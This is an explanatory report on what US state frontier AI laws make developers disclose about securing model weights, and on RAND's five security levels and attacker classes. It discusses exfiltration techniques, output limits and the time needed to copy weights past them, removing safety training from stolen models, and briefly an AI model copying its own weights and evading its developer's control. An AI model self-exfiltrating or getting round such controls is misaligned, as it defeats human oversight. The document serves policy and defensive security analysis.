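# What US state frontier AI laws make developers disclose about model weight security

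## What model weights are and why the public has an interest in their protection

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, turns text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights and adds the results, many billions of times, and then turns the final numbers back into text. The weights start as random numbers, and training adjusts them a little at a time, using an enormous amount of text, until the output is good. Anyone who copies the finished weights can run the model without its developer.

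California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act require the largest AI developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document that describes how the developer manages catastrophic risks. The framework must explain how the developer keeps outsiders and its own staff from taking or altering its unreleased model weights. Most people outside these companies will never see the security measures themselves, so the framework is about the best information they can get on who could steal a model.

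### The file and what a thief can do with it

The research organisation RAND said in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that the weights of the best models at the time took up terabytes, and it expected them to grow. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a trillion weights take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Sending that much data over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes nearly four and a half hours, which gives a developer who watches outgoing traffic some chance of noticing the transfer. RAND therefore considers the size of the file a help to the defender.

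Developers keep the weights file mostly in data centres, on the specialised chips that train and run the model, but some copies have been kept in less guarded places. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) said that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had weights on their own machines, including laptops, and expected this to become less common. A model that serves customers has to be online, so its developer cannot keep the weights entirely offline. But hardly anyone who uses the weights needs to read out the whole file, so the developer can put it behind a narrow interface that lets people run the model and makes copying hard.

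Training a model costs far more than running one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. It put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Besides the weights, a thief needs only servers with AI chips and the model's architecture, the layout that determines which numbers multiply which. The architecture is a much smaller secret that many more employees know, and a thief may be able to work it out from the structure of the weights.

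The thief also escapes the developer's safeguards. Some of these are on the developer's servers and don't come with the stolen file, such as filters on what users ask, monitoring for misuse and the power to close an account. The developer also trains the model itself to refuse dangerous requests, but Thiergart pointed out that a thief can remove this safety training. Doing so takes some further training on examples of the opposite behaviour. The developer cannot take the file back once copies are circulating. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports on a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024.

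A company has commercial reasons to guard something so expensive, since it would lose its lead over competitors if the model were stolen. The public could lose far more, because a stolen model might help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and nobody could switch it off. The state laws address harm on that scale. The California law (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one of contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. The definition covers risk from a developer's storage of a model as well as from its use. RAND argues for outside scrutiny on similar grounds, because if one security team misjudges the threat, the consequences can reach far beyond its employer. Heavy spending on security doesn't guarantee protection either, since US intelligence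 agencies, Google and Microsoft have all suffered severe breaches.

### Why unreleased models are the best target

Anyone can pay to use a model that is on sale. A thief who steals it gains a good deal by avoiding the safeguards and the fees, but the thief's rivals can buy much the same abilities. No one outside the developer can buy the abilities of a model that has not yet been released.

The Cipher Brief's opinion piece *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* makes this case from the standpoint of US rivalry with China. It focuses on future products still in testing and specialised systems that developers use to speed up their own AI research. A state that stole one of these specialised systems could use it to develop its own next generation of models, so it would still benefit from the theft after the stolen model was out of date. The piece also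 warns that foreign hackers might learn more about these internal models than the US government knows. It is advocacy, and it assumes that the goal is to keep the American lead. Its argument about the value of these models as targets doesn't depend on that assumption, since it applies to any thief who wants a model that isn't for sale.

"Unreleased weights" is a broader term than "unreleased model" because it includes the weights of models that a company sells access to but never lets anyone download. A framework ought to cover those weights as well as the weights of models that only employees use.

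### Weight theft, insight theft, distillation and open release

News reports tend not to distinguish between four ways a model's abilities can leave the company that built it. Securing the weights protects against only some of them.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets a finished model that they can run or adapt immediately, without doing any research, as Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) stress in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study that extends the 2024 report. But the thief gets only that one model, and the developer will go on to build better ones.

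Insight theft is the theft of methods, such as a better architecture, a recipe for cleaning training data, or a trick that makes training cheaper. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A thief who steals insights doesn't get a finished model, but can build one and its successors, given enough chips, data and engineers. For a country that has all three, insights could be more valuable than weights. They are also harder to guard. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism, on which modern language models rest, could have leaked through an overheard phone call, which monitoring for terabyte transfers would not catch. A 2023 breach of OpenAI's internal messaging system, which The Cipher Brief says exposed details of system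 design, was insight theft rather than weight theft. Stolen weights can also reveal some of the methods behind them. But the cybersecurity clause in the three state laws names only weights, so a developer can satisfy it without mentioning insights.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Someone can do this without stealing the stronger model's weights, by asking it many questions and keeping the answers. The copy is usually less capable than the original. Developers often distill their own models. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, for example, used distillation to pass the reasoning ability of its R1 model on to smaller, cheaper ones. Some people have also claimed that DeepSeek trained an earlier model, V3, on outputs from ChatGPT. If that is true, it doesn't show whether OpenAI's weights were secure, because securing weights does not prevent distillation. RAND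 includes distillation in its list of 38 ways to attack model weights because the list covers imitating a model as well as stealing it. A thief can also steal a large model and distill it into one that runs on fewer chips.

In an open release, a developer chooses to publish a model's weights for anyone to download. RAND notes that securing particular copies is then pointless. Whether a company should publish a powerful model is a serious question, but it concerns the company's judgement rather than its security. The state laws' disclosure duty covers only weights that the developer has not published.

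### The three laws, the five levels and the forecast

All three laws use the same two thresholds. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to do that many, and ten thousand such chips would need about four months. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained, or started to train, such a model and whose group had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must publish a framework. New York originally based its size test on computing power, but the legislature replaced it with California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

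These thresholds leave some models uncovered. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the computing threshold by October 2025, including ones from OpenAI and xAI, and that DeepSeek's latest had not. Better algorithms could also let someone train a dangerous model with less computing power than the threshold. California has partly provided for this by requiring its Department of Technology to recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to change the definitions.

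The three laws' starting dates differ more than their thresholds. California's law took effect on 1 January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. Illinois's governor signed its law in July 2026. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must register with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an independent auditor begin only on 1 January 2028. So in December 2026, only California's duties are in force. Latham & Watkins expects in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) that companies already complying in California and New York will need only modest adjustments for Illinois, and one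 framework may well serve all three states.

RAND's 2024 report provides a scale for assessing the security measures that a framework describes. Drawing on interviews with 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, RAND sorted attackers into five classes, from amateurs to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. It then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, based on which class of attacker each should withstand. RAND wanted to give companies and outsiders a shared understanding of how security measures translate into actual security. The levels grade protection against theft, but the laws also require developers to describe how they prevent tampering, which RAND left out of its scope. None of the three laws requires a developer to name a level, so readers have to work it out from the framework.

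*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes month by month what might happen as AI systems take over more and more of the work of AI research. In it, China steals the weights of the leading American company's best model. A companion piece on security by Romeo Dean grades protection by weights security level (WSL), a version of RAND's scale that adds a probability of success and a time limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same abbreviation for RAND's original levels, so "WSL3" can refer to either version. The scenario can't show that a theft will happen, but it describes a particular attacker, with a motive and a date, so readers can check whether the defences in any framework would stop that attacker.

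The task for someone holding a published framework is to say which attacker the developer's weights are safe from. "The framework doesn't give enough to tell" is a possible answer. The work goes in this order:

1. Establish what the law obliges the developer to write about weight security, and what it lets the developer leave out.
2. Learn how RAND defines the five levels and the attackers behind them.
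3. Decide which level the weights need, with the state theft in *AI 2027* as the test case.
4. Read what developers have published about their weight security.
5. Match the published description to a level.
6. Check whether the description is true.
7. Where the disclosure falls short, write a better one, which states a level without helping attackers.

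## What California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish

Each of the three state laws lists ten subjects that a frontier AI framework must cover, and weight security is the seventh on every list. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires the developer to describe its "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". The New York and Illinois laws use the same words. Developers choose whether to disclose anything beyond that about who could steal a model.

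A large frontier developer must also follow the framework it publishes and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anyone who has both versions can compare them, and should find a published reason if the developer has dropped a material security commitment.

### The clause word by word

None of the laws defines *cybersecurity practices*. A practice is something a company does, so a developer can comply by listing measures, such as encrypting the weights or limiting who can read them, without reporting how well they work. It is also unclear whether "cybersecurity" includes guards, locked server rooms and background checks on staff, which are important protections against a thief who is already in the building. An earlier New York bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education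 act* (2025, S6953-B), explicitly required "administrative, technical, and physical" protections. If a framework doesn't mention physical security, the developer may have nothing worth describing, or its lawyers may have read the clause narrowly.

The laws define a *model weight* as a number in a frontier model, which excludes the weights of any model below the threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that distils its best model into a smaller one could probably leave the smaller model out of its framework, even if that model kept much of the original's ability. S6953-B would have covered some of these smaller models by counting a distilled model as a frontier model if its computing cost more than $5 million.

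*Unreleased* is the hardest word in the clause to interpret. It most naturally describes the weights, so the clause covers models that are on sale but not available for download. But a developer that brings out a new model must also publish a transparency report giving its "release date", which for most models can only mean the day customers got access. A developer could therefore argue that a model on sale has been released, and that the clause covers only the models it keeps to itself. The argument is weak, because the weights are worth protecting for as long as they are secret, whether or not customers can use the model. Still, a developer that took this narrow view would describe the protection of only some of its weights, so it is worth checking which models the security part of a framework applies to.

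*Modification* covers tampering, such as an employee secretly retraining a model to obey a hidden instruction, and *transfer* covers copying the file out. Neither word covers an intruder who runs the model on the developer's own servers and takes only its answers. The laws' definition of a reportable incident lists unauthorised access separately from tampering and copying, so the drafters had a broader term available and did not use it here.

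*Internal or external parties* means everyone. Internal parties are employees and contractors, so a developer can't comply by writing only about outside hackers. External parties range from a lone amateur to a foreign intelligence service. The word "parties" helps in New York and Illinois because it surely covers foreign governments. "Persons" would leave them out, since both states define a "person" as an individual, a company or some other nongovernmental group.

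Whether an AI model can be a party is less clear. A model copying its own weights out of the developer's servers would fit more naturally under the tenth subject on the list, the risks of using models inside the company, which include a model getting around the developer's oversight.

### What the clause leaves out

The developer must describe how it protects the weights from internal and external parties, but it need not say which of them it expects to stop. The clause does not specify classes of attacker, set a minimum standard or require any particular security measure. It also does not require figures, such as how many people can read the weights.

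The second subject on the list is more demanding than the security clause, because the developer must describe the thresholds it uses to judge whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk. The laws don't require developers to describe comparable thresholds for security, so a developer can describe how well it guards a model only in general terms, even if it defines precisely when that model becomes dangerous.

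Some other subjects on the list come close to filling the gap. The developer must describe how its framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices. These could include a security standard, but the developer chooses which standards to use. It must also describe how it uses third parties to assess whether its mitigations of catastrophic risk work. If it counts weight security as a mitigation, this ought to include outside tests of that security, but the developer could instead hire outsiders only to test how its models behave.

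The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September, told legislators that the bill prescribed no particular standards and simply required developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks. It described the security clause as calling for "a summary" of the safeguards on the model weights. Even with the words "whether and how", a developer probably could not comply by admitting that it does almost nothing, because the laws define a framework as documented technical and organisational protocols to manage, assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, and a document without such protocols would not meet that definition.

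The transparency report may add a little detail about how a large developer secured a new model, because it must summarise the risk assessments for that model and the other steps the developer took under its framework. But the developer must publish this only when it deploys the model, which means making it available to outsiders. For a model that only employees use, the developer sends summaries of its risk assessments to a state agency, by default every three months, and all three laws exempt those summaries from public records requests. The public is therefore sure to get only the framework's general description for the models that a thief would most want.

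### "Approaches" and "handles in detail"

The three laws share the clause on model weights but introduce it differently. California requires the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each listed subject. That word is weak enough that *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an early summary of the law, put it in quotation marks. New York's final text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (S8828, 2026), requires developers to describe "in detail" how they "handle" each subject. The Illinois General Assembly went back to "approaches" and left out "in detail".

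A developer might write that it protects its model weights from insiders and outsiders with access controls, encryption and monitoring, in line with industry practice. That describes an approach, and California's attorney general would have trouble proving otherwise. New York's attorney general could object that the sentence has no detail. It leaves out who has access, what the monitoring is meant to detect and what happens when an alarm goes off, so it hardly describes how the developer handles security.

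The drafting history would help New York's attorney general in court. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to describe their protocols "in specific detail". The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) show that the legislature removed those words and added "approaches". Courts tend to assume that such deletions are deliberate. Three business groups wrote at the time that they appreciated the change, in a letter that the Assembly committee quotes. New York's legislators wrote their final text a few months after California's became law. They copied most of it word for word but restored a demand for detail, and it would be hard to persuade a judge that they did so by accident.

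The difference may also have little effect. How much detail is enough is a matter of degree, and no court has ruled on it because New York's law is not yet in force. All three states require developers to describe the same subject, so a developer could write pages about its encryption without mentioning foreign intelligence services. Developers have their own reason to stay vague, because they must comply with whatever they publish or risk a civil penalty, and every specific promise is one they could break.

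New York's "in detail" wording will probably matter more when companies draft their frameworks than in any lawsuit. A company that writes one framework for all three states will have to meet New York's standard, and its lawyers will usually find it safer to add a few paragraphs than to argue over what "in detail" means. If so, frameworks should get longer and more specific around 1 January 2027, when New York's law takes effect. A developer that hasn't changed its security section by then presumably thinks the section was already detailed enough or the difference in wording is unimportant.

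### What a developer may redact

The redaction rule is the same in all three states. A developer may remove text from a published document where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with state or federal law. It must describe the character of the redaction and justify it in the published version, "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction". It must keep the unredacted information for five years.

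Developers may redact the framework to protect cybersecurity, so the rule affects the description of weight security more than any other part. The main limit is that a redaction must be "necessary". A developer can easily justify hiding the make and version of its firewall, because an attacker could look up the flaws. It would be harder to justify hiding whether it has planned for theft by a foreign state. But the developer makes the first decision, and outsiders can't tell whether a redaction was necessary without seeing what it covers. The duty to describe redactions has a similar weakness, because the developer may describe less where the description would itself reveal sensitive information.

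Business groups thought even this was too much. The California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet argued in their letter that the law should exempt sensitive information from disclosure, rather than make developers justify each redaction. Their worry was reasonable, and they cited the expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had commissioned, which advised that developers can safely publish general details about their models' risks but should be careful with specific vulnerabilities.

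In practice, the law gives them much of what they wanted, because the redaction rule applies only to text that a developer has written and then removed. A developer that leaves the details out of its framework from the start has nothing to redact or justify, and no unredacted version to keep. Leaving them out is easy under California's wording, "approaches", and riskier under New York's, "in detail".

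Redactions in a framework show that the developer wrote down something specific, and the note beside them should explain what kind of information was removed and why. A reader learns much less from a framework that contains only generalities and no redactions.

### When a developer must report a theft

A framework describes how a developer tries to prevent theft. Developers must also report each "critical safety incident" to the state, and this separate duty determines whether anyone outside the company hears about a successful theft. California allows 15 days from discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. In all three states, unauthorised access to, tampering with or exfiltration of model weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

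Suppose a foreign intelligence service copies the weights of an unreleased model and uses them to speed up its own AI research. If nobody has been hurt when the developer discovers the theft a month later, the theft does not meet this definition and the developer need not report it on that ground. The laws set a shorter deadline of 24 hours for dangers that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, so it wouldn't cover this theft either.

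Legislators added the injury condition to SB 53 deliberately. A July draft counted any unauthorised access to weights or exfiltration of them as a critical safety incident, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025). By September, the committee's list of changes made to meet opponents' concerns included limiting certain incidents to those that "actually result in harm". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* reads the final text the same way, giving "harms resulting from unauthorized access to model weights" as an example of an incident.

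One could still argue that developers must report a quiet theft on other grounds. Critical safety incidents also include harm from the "materialization of a catastrophic risk," and such a risk can come from a developer's *storage* of a model. A developer that lets a spy copy its weights has stored them badly. Damage to or loss of property, including intangible property, is enough if it exceeds $1 billion. The weights of a leading model could well be worth more than that, so the theft itself could count as the harm.

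The argument fails on the rest of the definition. The loss has to arise from an incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

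In an ordinary theft the model does none of these, because people break in and take it. The developer loses control of the model because of what the thief does, not what the model does, and the thief then controls it. The billion dollars in losses would also be hard to prove, because the developer still has the weights and has lost only exclusive possession of them. The most obvious measure of that loss is the fall in the company's value, but the laws don't count lost equity value.

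The argument would be stronger if the attacker had used a frontier model that broke into the developer's systems and carried out the theft without human supervision, because a frontier model would then have committed a cyberattack. The definition doesn't require the model to be the developer's own. The developer could still dispute the size of the loss, but the claim would no longer fail at the first step.

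Because of the word "storage", a developer's work on catastrophic risk must cover what someone could do with a model stolen from its servers, such as building a weapon. However, the duty to report begins only after the harm has occurred and the developer has learned of it, which is too late to warn anyone about the theft.

The eighth subject on the framework list is how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so a developer can leave quiet thefts out of that part of its framework as well. Another law might require it to disclose a theft, or it might choose to tell the authorities. But incident reports to the state are confidential, and the public sees only anonymised annual summaries. A reader of a framework therefore can't treat the absence of reported thefts as evidence that the security it describes works.

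### How the duty shrank

Earlier bills in California and New York required more than the laws that followed. The table compares each text's weight security requirements.

| Text | What the developer had to describe | Attackers named | Theft of weights with no injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, July 2025 draft | Its practices, "in specific detail" | Internal or external parties | Reportable |
| SB 53, enacted September 2025 | How it "approaches" its practices | Internal or external parties | Not reportable as weight theft |
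| New York S6953-B, passed June 2025 | Reasonable protections that "appropriately reduce" the risk | "Sophisticated actors" | Reportable if it showed an increased risk of critical harm |
| New York S8828, signed March 2026 | "In detail", how it "handles" its practices | Internal or external parties | Not reportable as weight theft |
| Illinois, signed July 2026 | How it "approaches" its practices | Internal or external parties | Not reportable as weight theft |

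California's first attempt, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers to protect their models, not just describe how they did so. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both this bill and SB 53. Under SB 1047, developers would have had to put cybersecurity protections in place before training a model, including protections against "sophisticated actors". The bill also provided for outside audits and would have let the attorney general request unredacted records.

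Newsom vetoed it for reasons that had little to do with weight security. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models and applied strict standards to them even for basic uses. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI was developing. His expert group published a report in June 2025 that had transparency as a main theme. SB 53 then dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, and Wiener amended it in July to carry out the group's recommendations.

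The July draft required more disclosure than the enacted law does. According to the committee's July analysis, a developer would have had to explain both its cybersecurity practices and how it secures unreleased weights. The first duty applied to cybersecurity in general, so it should have included how the developer protects its code and research methods. The enacted clause covers only practices that secure the weights.

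The cuts came at the end of the legislative session. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, for the San Francisco Public Press, that an amendment weakened the bill on 29 August and that a second round had made dozens of additions and deletions by 5 September. Wiener's communications director said the changes resulted from discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Senator Wiener could not recall many of the details when the newspaper asked him about the changes on 17 September.

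The committee's explanation that the changes addressed opponents' concerns is consistent with the business groups' letter, at least for the reduction in detail. None of these accounts identifies who asked for the injury condition. The San Francisco Public Press later reported in *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the final version "removed requirements to report code theft". That is roughly right, though the law covers weights rather than code, and a developer must still report a theft that injures someone. The article also lists permission to redact trade secrets among the changes that weakened the bill, but the July draft already contained that permission.

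The committee's list of supporters includes at least one group worried about theft, the AI Futures Project, whose *AI 2027* scenario has China stealing a leading model's weights. The committee cautioned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the last amendments.

New York's legislators passed S6953-B in June 2025, before Wiener added the disclosure duties to SB 53. The bill would have required developers to describe protections that, if they worked, would appropriately reduce the risk of unauthorised access leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". It did not define those actors, but a foreign intelligence service would clearly be one. A developer could hardly have complied without addressing theft by states, which the enacted laws allow it to leave out.

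S6953-B also let the attorney general and the state's homeland security division request a fuller version of the developer's protocol than the published one, with redactions only where federal law required them. The developer had to keep a full copy for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. S8828 gives officials no such right to see the unredacted framework, and it shortens the retention period to a flat five years.

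Under S6953-B, a developer could have had to report a theft of weights even if nobody was hurt, provided the theft gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, through a weapon of mass destruction or an AI model's own criminal conduct. A government's theft of a model that could help build such a weapon would have had a fair chance of meeting that test, though the developer could have argued that a government that wanted only a research tool had not raised the risk. Today a developer can point to the injury condition instead of arguing about risk.

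The old bill was weaker in two ways. Its security clause did not mention insiders, and the bill did not require developers to describe or justify their redactions. But it did not list cybersecurity as a ground for redaction, so a developer that wanted to hide a security measure would have had to rely on public safety, trade secrets or another permitted ground.

New York changed its bill because Governor Kathy Hochul would not accept it as it stood. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* explains that a New York governor can negotiate changes with the legislature's leaders and the bill's sponsor, and the legislature then passes them separately as "chapter amendments". Hochul signed S6953-B on 19 December 2025 on the basis of such an agreement. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* calls the agreed version "narrower and less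 punitive" than the one that passed in June. Hochul signed S8828, which put the agreement into law, on 27 March 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*, it was meant to bring New York closer to California.

Two quite different texts circulate under the name "RAISE Act". S8828 repealed and replaced the whole S6953-B article, so any copy of the New York law that contains the phrase "sophisticated actors" is the superseded version. The Assembly's companion bill, *A. 9449*, matches S8828 on the weight clause, the verbs, the redaction rule and the definition of a critical safety incident, so either bill can be used for those.

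Illinois also adopted the weaker wording. The Daily Herald reported that the state based its law on those of California and New York. Illinois took the term "approaches" from California and the 72-hour deadline from New York, along with the injury condition that both states had adopted. It added an independent audit, which neither of the other laws requires, but did not restore any mention of sophisticated actors. The laws don't distinguish one attacker from another, so a reader who wants to know whether a framework's measures would stop a nation-state will have to look elsewhere for a way to do so.

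## How RAND's five security levels are defined

Each of RAND's five security levels is a set of defences matched to one class of attacker. To define the levels, the researchers listed techniques for stealing weights, estimated which classes of attacker could use each technique, and then chose defences to match each class.

### The five classes of attacker

RAND calls the classes operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, and defines them by the people, time and money behind a single operation.

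| Class | Team | Time | Budget | What the attacker starts with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's legitimate access | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
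| OC4 | About 100 people with varied skills, including human intelligence and physical operations | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state resources such as legal cover | Standard operations of leading intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | About 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

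Each class sets a rough upper limit on an operation's capabilities and includes everything that the classes below it can do. The classes describe operations, not organisations, so one government can appear in several of them. Its hackers might run a low-priority campaign at OC2, more than a hundred standard operations a year at OC4, and a handful at OC5. A developer that says it defends against "nation-states" therefore hasn't specified which class it means. The distinction matters because an OC5 operation has ten times the people and a hundred times the budget of an OC4 one.

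The budgets understate what states can do because they cover only the specific operation, and an intelligence agency has usually already paid for most of its tools and access. RAND also assumes that the state is foreign and acting in secret. A developer would find it much harder to protect its model weights from its own government if that government were willing to use its powers against the developer.

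OC3 includes both professional gangs and lone insiders. The insider has far less money and skill but may be a senior researcher who works with the weights every day. RAND put them in one class because defending against either costs about the same, although the defences only partly overlap. An employee recruited and directed by a foreign intelligence service is part of a larger operation, so stopping that employee would take more than SL3.

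### How RAND matched defences to attackers

RAND listed 38 techniques for stealing model weights, in nine categories. Four categories belong to ordinary computer security: running unauthorised code, misusing credentials, undermining the access control system and bypassing it. These contain only 15 of the techniques. The other five cover weaknesses specific to AI, access to hard-to-reach data and networks, physical access, suppliers, and the recruitment or coercion of people. Extra effort in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another, so a developer with excellent software security could still lose its weights through a supplier.

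The researchers included most techniques because someone had used them successfully in the real world. They also included some that most experts who commented thought were new but likely to work, and a few that several experts said states already use in secret.

The experts then estimated the chance that an operation in each class would succeed with each technique. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a score of 5 means more than 80%. A defence belongs at the lowest security level whose attackers score above 1 on the technique it guards against. Bribery, for example, scores 1 for OC1 and OC2 but 4 for OC3, so defences against it start at SL3. Placing an agent among job applicants scores 1 up to OC3 and 3 for OC4, so by the same rule defences against it belong at SL4. RAND adjusted the results in further rounds with the experts, and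 the final levels don't strictly follow the scores.

The scores rate attacks on an average technology company with only SL1 protection, and an attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so the scores are not the odds of losing the weights. Each score also covers only one operation. A technique with a 15% chance of working scores 1, which RAND treats as infeasible, but ten independent attempts would have an 80% chance of at least one success.

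### The benchmarks for SL1 and SL2

Each level has a definition, which specifies the attacker a system should stop, and a benchmark, which lists the measures RAND estimates to be the minimum for doing so. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" all or most attackers of the matching class. The SL5 definition is weaker, describing a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most top-priority operations" of the most capable states. RAND doesn't put a number on "likely", but the version of the scale in *AI 2027* does.

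The benchmarks cover weights wherever they are used, including during training and research, in internal tools and the public-facing service, and on servers that another organisation runs.

SL1 is roughly what a careful technology company does anyway. The company stores the weights mostly with a standard cloud provider, encrypts them, limits and logs access, and requires two-factor authentication. RAND believes these measures would stop only the most trivial attackers.

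SL2 means following industry best practice throughout the company. The weights stay on servers and never on laptops, so a company whose researchers kept them on their own machines, as Thiergart described in 2025, would fall short. Staff who work with the weights log in with a physical security key, and the system records their actions in a log that nobody can edit. The developer also guards its offices, reviews its suppliers' security and rewards outsiders who report flaws. But the whole relevant development team may still have access, and researchers may make extra copies on internal servers if the same protections apply there. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks to a system at this level.

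### SL3 and the insider

At SL3 the developer has to assume that the attacker already has some access, whether as an employee or through an employee's computer. The main defence is to let almost nobody read the weights directly. Employees can't make their own copies, and even authorised staff must work through an arrangement that makes copying hard. RAND suggests several:

- Approved functions that do one job, such as taking a prompt and returning the model's answer.
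- A secure environment in which researchers can run any code on the weights but can take out only a little data, for example less than 1% of the weights' size per year.
- An isolated room with no network connection, where staff can use the weights freely but can't bring storage devices in or out.

RAND suggests a data limit of 1 gigabyte a month for each approved researcher. At that rate, one person would need 83 years to take out a one-terabyte model. But a compressed or partial copy might be nearly as useful, so developers should assume that the weights are effectively at least ten times smaller, which cuts the time to about eight years. RAND gives 50 as an example of a cap on the number of accounts with this limit, and an attacker who controlled all 50 would need only two months. The data limit is therefore a good defence against a few dishonest researchers, but the developer has to rely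 on monitoring and its other defences against an attacker who controls all the accounts.

The benchmark also limits how many people have each kind of access: 100 for the environment with limited output, 50 for the isolated room and 20 for making copies of the weights. Each full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some experts insisted that weights can't be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Even the looser limits would change how researchers work, because many popular tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings need full access to the weights.

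SL3 is the first level with an insider threat programme. The developer checks the background of every employee and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It also trains staff to report worrying behaviour by colleagues. A US Defense Department study found that in almost 40% of cases where a court convicted an employee of taking data, people had noticed something before the arrest.

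Physical security also becomes stricter. At least two locked doors or staffed checkpoints stand between any public space and the servers, and guards regularly search for intruders and hidden devices. Cloud customers usually share hardware with other companies, but the servers that hold the weights can't be shared.

Finally, the developer needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold even if the other fails completely. Testers attack each layer separately, and the system fails the test if either layer fails.

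### SL4 and the intelligence agency

An intelligence agency may know of many software flaws that nobody else has found. At SL4 the developer therefore stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. It keeps the weights in a protected setup that is physically separate from everything else and can be a single server or a data centre. RAND suspects that standard cloud services can't provide this. Every connection to the outside goes through simple, specialised hardware that can pass requests to the model but can't run arbitrary code.

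Hardware also limits how much data can leave each year, to perhaps 5% of the weights' size. For a one-terabyte model, that is about 1.6 kilobytes a second, or some 260 words of English. A busy public chatbot produces far more, so its developer would have to run a separate copy on each of many protected setups, which the benchmark allows. Even under this limit, a thief who could use a copy a tenth of the size could get it out in two years. RAND wants more research on where to set the limit, and its experts disagreed heatedly about whether to have one. Some thought output limits were extremely useful and cost little, while others thought they were ineffective and would badly disrupt legitimate work.

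The experts agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected area that its owner's other software can't read. The key never leaves that area, and only approved code can run there. In 2024 the technology was not ready for large-scale use on AI chips, and the available versions did not protect against physical attacks. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes gaps that remained two years later. Some of the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depended on a separate processor, and commercial products still weren't designed to protect against physical attacks.

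Much of SL4 concerns people and how the company runs:

- Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the protected setup, and no one or two people can reach it without further approval.
- A change to the code that handles the weights must wait, for example for 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to spot a malicious one.
- Staff with direct access go through a reliability programme like the one that the US military uses for people who handle nuclear weapons.
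- The developer vets its investors, who might otherwise press it to weaken its security.
- The security team can veto decisions about products and working conditions, even commercially important ones.
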